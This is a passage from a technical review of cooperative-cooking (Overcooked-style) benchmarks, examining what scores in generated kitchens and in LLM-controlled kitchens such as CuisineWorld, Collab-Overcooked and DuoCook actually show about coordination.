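$$J_{\text{old}}(\pi,\pi)-J_{\text{new}}(\pi,\sigma)=\big[J_{\text{old}}(\pi,\pi)-J_{\text{new}}(\pi,\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\text{new}}(\pi,\pi)-J_{\text{new}}(\pi,\sigma)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the new partner, and "old" and "new" refer to the kitchen. The first bracket is the agent's loss from not knowing the kitchen, and the second is its further loss from then not knowing its partner. If we take the 217 points as the score in a familiar kitchen, the first bracket is about 207. An agent that earns only 9.5 points with a copy of itself can lose very little more with a stranger, so the test can hardly measure coordination.

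The second bracket can even be negative. Ruhdorfer and colleagues paired their agents with two groups of 24 partners, trained at different skill levels by Fictitious Co-Play and maximum entropy training. They found the expert partners were mainly responsible for the scores. To get an idea of what the partners achieve without competent help, they also tested a player that never moves and one that acts at random. The PAIRED agents did better than both, but often only slightly better than the random player. Without these comparisons, a reader might have credited the agents with soups that their partners made.

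The generated kitchens may also have taught the agents little about cooperation. The methods tended to produce open spaces and failed to design layouts where players have to pass items over a counter or move around a circuit.

### Later results in unseen kitchens

Other researchers have since had much more success. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* trains agents on generated kitchens for more than seven times as long as Ruhdorfer and colleagues did, and ensures that soup can be made in every kitchen. Its generator takes the walls from one of the five original layouts, then places the pots, dispensers and serving points at random. The original layouts are therefore only partly unseen, since the agents have practised moving around the same walls. These differences probably help to explain why these agents can cook in the original kitchens when the earlier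 ones mostly could not.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 layouts and tested its agents with a human proxy on five layouts they had not seen. Its agents scored higher on all five than agents trained with the baseline methods.

The most recent of these methods, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varies the partner as well as the kitchen. It trains a group of self-play agents on generated kitchens, then trains a new agent with this group, again on generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires some prediction of its partner's actions. In cross-play on the five original layouts, it scored higher on average than agents trained specifically on each layout. On 100 further generated layouts, the agents trained on a single kitchen failed, and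 the new method also beat training with varied kitchens alone.

The same paper separates the effect of the layout from that of the partner in a simpler game, where two players have to meet at the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions coped well with new positions. When the partner was new too, their score dropped to about half that of agents trained with the paper's own method, so the partner's effect is large enough to measure in this game. The paper also reports conflicting habits in Overcooked agents that had trained on many kitchens. In one situation in Counter Circuit, some preferred to walk left with their onion and others to go to the pot above them.

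A high score with a new partner in a new kitchen rules out a memorised route and a private code, but one player could still have done all the work if everything was within reach. The generator that takes its walls from the original layouts also adds extra pots, dispensers and serving points at random, so one player may be able to reach all the equipment for a soup even in a kitchen with the walls of Forced Coordination. An average over 100 such kitchens would be better evidence of cooperation if the researchers reported the kitchens that require two players separately, or gave the score with an idle partner in each kitchen.

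## Kitchens played by language models

A language model can choose the cooks' actions while the game is running, instead of writing a policy as code beforehand. Benchmarks that test this usually add recipes, deadlines or conversation to the original kitchen. The model normally picks whole operations, such as chopping an onion, and a program handles the walking. The number of finished dishes therefore depends on much more than cooperation. In some of these kitchens, one model controls every cook, so there is no independent partner.

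### One dispatcher for several cooks

*MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CuisineWorld, a text-only kitchen in which one language model directs two to four cooks. At every step, the model reads the state of the whole kitchen and gives each cook a command, such as to go to the blender or switch it on. Any cook can reach any location, so the cooks never have to get past each other in a corridor.

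New orders arrive at a fixed interval, and an order fails if nobody serves it in time. The researchers run each level with several intervals and average the completion rates to get a collaboration score:

$$\mathrm{CoS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{c_i}{c_i+f_i}.$$

Here $c_i$ and $f_i$ are the numbers of completed and failed orders at the $i$-th interval, and $M$ is the number of intervals, normally five. GPT-4's results on one level show what the score averages.

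| Interval between orders | Two cooks | Rate | Four cooks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 of 26 | 38% | 16 of 27 | 59% |
| Second | 10 of 17 | 59% | 16 of 19 | 84% |
| Third | 11 of 13 | 85% | 15 of 17 | 88% |
| Fourth | 12 of 12 | 100% | 12 of 13 | 92% |
| Longest | 11 of 11 | 100% | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Collaboration score | | 0.764 | | 0.848 |

With two cooks, GPT-4 completed between 10 and 12 orders at every interval. The completion rate rose from 38% to 100% mainly because fewer orders arrived. Each interval has equal weight, so the score of 0.764 is higher than the share of all orders completed, which was 54 of 79, or 68%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.686 for the same two-cook setting, with slightly different counts.)

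At the shortest interval between orders, four cooks completed 16 orders and two cooks completed 10. At the longest interval, both teams completed every order and so scored the same. Over all 12 levels, the average score was 0.673 with two cooks and 0.692 with four. GPT-4 may have made poor use of the extra cooks, or there may often have been too few orders to keep them busy.

Gong and colleagues also had 12 people play alone or with cooks that the model directed. People completed a larger share of orders with one such cook than alone, but adding a second or third made no significant difference, and players often felt sidelined.

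### Half a kitchen each

One cook can complete many of CuisineWorld's dishes alone. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to prevent this. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, are each run by a language model and send each other messages in ordinary language. Alice has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while Bob has the pot, oven and serving point. They share only a counter, as in Forced Coordination. Only one of them knows the recipe, so that agent must tell the other what to do.

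Each of the 30 tasks is to make a single dish within 1.5 times the shortest possible time, so the main result is a success rate instead of a delivery count. The tasks fall into six levels, according to how many collaborative actions they require.

A failure doesn't show which agent went wrong. To find out, Sun and colleagues compare each agent's actions with handwritten reference sequences that complete the dish. For a reference of $m$ actions, the trajectory efficiency score is

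$$\mathrm{TES}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)D}{m+\beta^2 n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions the agent has taken and $D$ is the largest number of them that match the reference in the right order. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.95 and use whichever reference gives the highest score. An agent that takes all eight actions in a reference scores 1, or 0.89 if it also takes two unnecessary ones.

They then check how each collaboration changes this score. An agent's request must name the actions its partner should take, such as picking up an apple and putting it on the counter. The request is correct if those actions would raise the partner's score. Initiating capability is the share of required collaborations that have a correct request. Responding capability is the share in which the partner's actual response raises its score.

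These measures help locate failures, but they don't fully separate the two abilities. If Bob asks for the wrong ingredient and Alice brings it, her response counts as a failure because it doesn't advance the recipe, even though she did what he asked.

The first version of the study tested ten models. GPT-4o was the strongest overall, succeeding in 94% of attempts at level 1, 68% at level 3 and 4% at level 6. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at initiating. Ten people who did the tasks through a special interface had near-perfect results at every level. In the published version, Sun and colleagues tested 13 models and again found shortcomings in active collaboration and continuous adaptation.

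Part of the decline may have little to do with the partner. In a separate test on level 3 recipes, models handled the first collaborative action well and did worse on later ones. When the researchers moved a later action to the start of the recipe, the models did much better at it. They had apparently been losing track of where they were in a long recipe, which lowers the success rate just as poor teamwork does.

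### Later results with the same recipes

Success in Collab-Overcooked also depends on what researchers tell the agents. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* (2025) found that larger models collaborated better, in both self-play and cross-play, when the instructions explained how to collaborate. Without such instructions, models struggled to find an effective method, and the advantage of larger models no longer held. A high success rate with detailed instructions therefore shows that agents can follow a procedure for working together, but not that they could devise one.

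*Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds kitchens where either agent can finish alone, so collaboration serves only to improve efficiency. Like the research on constructive interdependence, it examines records of play, but it also checks what resulted from the agents' messages. Teams of models from three families often had high success while taking redundant actions and fulfilling their partners' requests late or not at all. Results also depended strongly on which model took which role.

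*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two copies of a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in a different kitchen at six difficulty levels. The copies shared every station, acted at the same time and could not send messages. They succeeded nearly every time, which made the success rate uninformative, so the researchers counted dishes per 50-step game instead.

The copies' main difficulty was that they reasoned alike. Both might choose the same station, notice the collision, and then switch to the same alternative. They averaged 2.41 dishes per game with an ordinary reasoning prompt, 3.09 when each was prompted to predict its partner's next action, and 3.67 when each was instead prompted to work out a division of labour from the state of the kitchen and its own title, Chef or Assistant.

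The division-of-labour method hardly depends on watching the partner. Yuan and colleagues divided the dish count at each level by the count with the ordinary prompt, then averaged the ratios over the levels. The average was 1.67 for division of labour and 1.41 for predicting the partner. With the partner's past actions hidden, the division-of-labour average fell to 1.54, which was not a significant drop. The two copies of the model could still see the state of the kitchen but did not need to know who had done what. Two copies of one model can thus serve more dishes because they independently arrive at the same plan. Yuan and colleagues note that agents with different reasoning styles may arrive at different plans.

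### Orders, tips and streaks in DuoCook

*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) again has one model control both players. It is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The 20 maps are three-dimensional kitchens based on levels of the video game. In some, the players have to share equipment or deal with moving floors and counters. In three, they work in separate areas and must pass items across a counter.

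A game lasts 4,000 simulator steps. One order arrives at the start and another every 1,000 steps, making four in all, and each expires after 3,000 steps. A correct delivery earns

$$R=20+m\,b(w)$$

points, where $w$ is how long the order has waited. The basic tip $b(w)$ is 8 points for the first 1,350 steps, then 5, then 3, and nothing in the last 450 steps. The multiplier $m$ rewards a streak of deliveries. It is 1 for the first two, then 2, 3 and 4, and an expired order resets the streak.

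Three prompt deliveries in a row earn 28 + 28 + 36 = 92 points, while three that barely meet their deadlines earn 60. The points therefore depend on timing as well as the number of deliveries. The table gives the share of orders completed, which is closer to a delivery count, for five models and a scripted program, with 80 orders over the 20 maps.

| Controller | Orders completed | Share | Maps with a delivery |
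|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 35.0% | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 | 28.8% | 16 |
| Scripted program | 17 | 21.3% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 12.5% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 8.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 7.5% | 6 |

The script reads every station's exact location and the list of possible operations directly from the simulator, then follows fixed priorities. It shows that some orders can be completed in the time allowed, but a better scheduler could serve more.

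GPT-6 Astra completed 11 more dishes than the script, and 6 of that difference came from the three maps with separate areas. On those maps, it completed 7 of 12 orders and the script completed 1, because the script gives passing items its lowest priority. On the other 17 maps, GPT-6 Astra completed 21 dishes and the script completed 16.

Each model played each map only once in each condition, so the results don't show how much its score would vary between runs. The conditions made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra completed 28 orders when the players could keep a shared notebook, 31 without the notebook, and 21 with no notebook and much shorter instructions. That range of 10 orders is almost as large as its lead over the script.

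### One controller or two agents

Jiao and colleagues call their subject two-player coordination because the players must divide complementary work, share equipment and pass items to each other for a common score. The model also chooses each player's actions in separate calls. They distinguish this kind of coordination from predicting what an independent partner will do, and acknowledge that their metrics don't directly measure the quality of coordination.

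The distinction matters for what a score can show. A single controller chooses a joint policy $\Pi$ for both players, while two agents follow separate policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Any pair of separate policies is also a possible joint policy, so with the same information available,

$$\max_{\Pi}J(\Pi)\;\geq\;\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}J(\pi_1,\pi_2)\;\geq\;J(\pi_1,\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ is the policy of a partner that the first agent did not choose. An agent that meets a stranger has to cope with $\sigma$. A single controller never does, since it decides for itself when the second cook will bring the plate.

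A high score when one model controls both players is therefore evidence of scheduling. The model kept both players busy, avoided sending them to the same chopping board, and perhaps had one prepare a salad while a soup boiled. It did not have to detect that a partner had a different plan. This is true even on maps where a delivery would normally show that two agents contributed, because neither player can finish a dish alone.

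CuisineWorld is most clearly a single-agent problem, because the dispatcher issues all the commands together. Gong and colleagues formulate it as "a single-agent and fully-observable decision-making problem". DuoCook is closer to two copies of one model playing together. Each call remembers only what the text supplies about earlier calls, and each player's recent decisions are hidden from the other. But the text also lists the other player's current operation, its destination and the stations it has claimed. Yuan and colleagues' copies had to avoid collisions without this information, as an agent would with most human partners.

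The notebook let DuoCook's players share what they had seen. Scores rose for three models and fell for two, and none of the changes was statistically reliable. This is weak evidence that missing information about the other player was not the main obstacle.

Researchers could turn DuoCook into a test with independent partners by having a different model control each player and removing the announcements. If GPT-6 Astra still did well when paired with Muse Spark 1.3, its score would be stronger evidence of cooperation than the present 35%.

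### Seeing, moving and thinking time

DuoCook's text does not list where the stations are, so a model has to find them mainly from a picture of the kitchen with a labelled grid. Jiao and colleagues count a command as valid if the operation is possible and the target is within one cell of the right station. GPT-6 Astra's commands were valid 84.7% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 49.7%. A model with a good plan can still serve nothing if it misreads the grid. Valid commands don't guarantee a high score either. Claude Opus 5 had the third-highest rate of valid commands, 70.6%, but the second-lowest score. The researchers did not test the models without images, so the effect of vision on the score is unknown. The script doesn't have to find stations in a picture, so comparing its score with a model's doesn't measure scheduling ability alone.

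The instructions supply the recipes, so the models don't have to discover them, but they still have to carry out the steps in order. The full version is about 3,600 words and also describes the stations and gives advice on strategy. The short version is about 440 words and keeps the recipes. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lower with the short version, though neither drop was statistically significant, and the other three models' scores hardly changed.

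DuoCook's software walks the players to their targets, which removes another source of failure. When Biswas and colleagues let language models choose individual movements in their *NestRL* experiments, the models often failed even at tasks that one player could do alone. They therefore gave the models ready-made skills, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a dish. With individual movements, a low score could have come from poor navigation even if the model understood its partner.

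Response time also matters when the game runs in real time. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for a version of Overcooked in which people and agents act about three times a second. A call to a large model could take from seconds to minutes, and an agent would miss about 15 actions during even a five-second call. The agent therefore used a large model to interpret what the person said, a smaller one to choose the next operation, and a script to carry it out. In games with people, it scored about 50% higher than agents that lacked one of these parts, and people preferred it.

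DuoCook avoids the delay by pausing the kitchen whenever a model is thinking, so a fast model and a slow one that make the same choices get the same score. Long walks and badly sequenced work use up time before an order's deadline, but deliberation does not. Jiao and colleagues say that the benchmark does not test real-time reaction. Pausing makes it easier to compare the models' plans, but a human partner would have to stop whenever the model was thinking. If the game kept running, the person might already have a plate by the time the model decided to fetch one.
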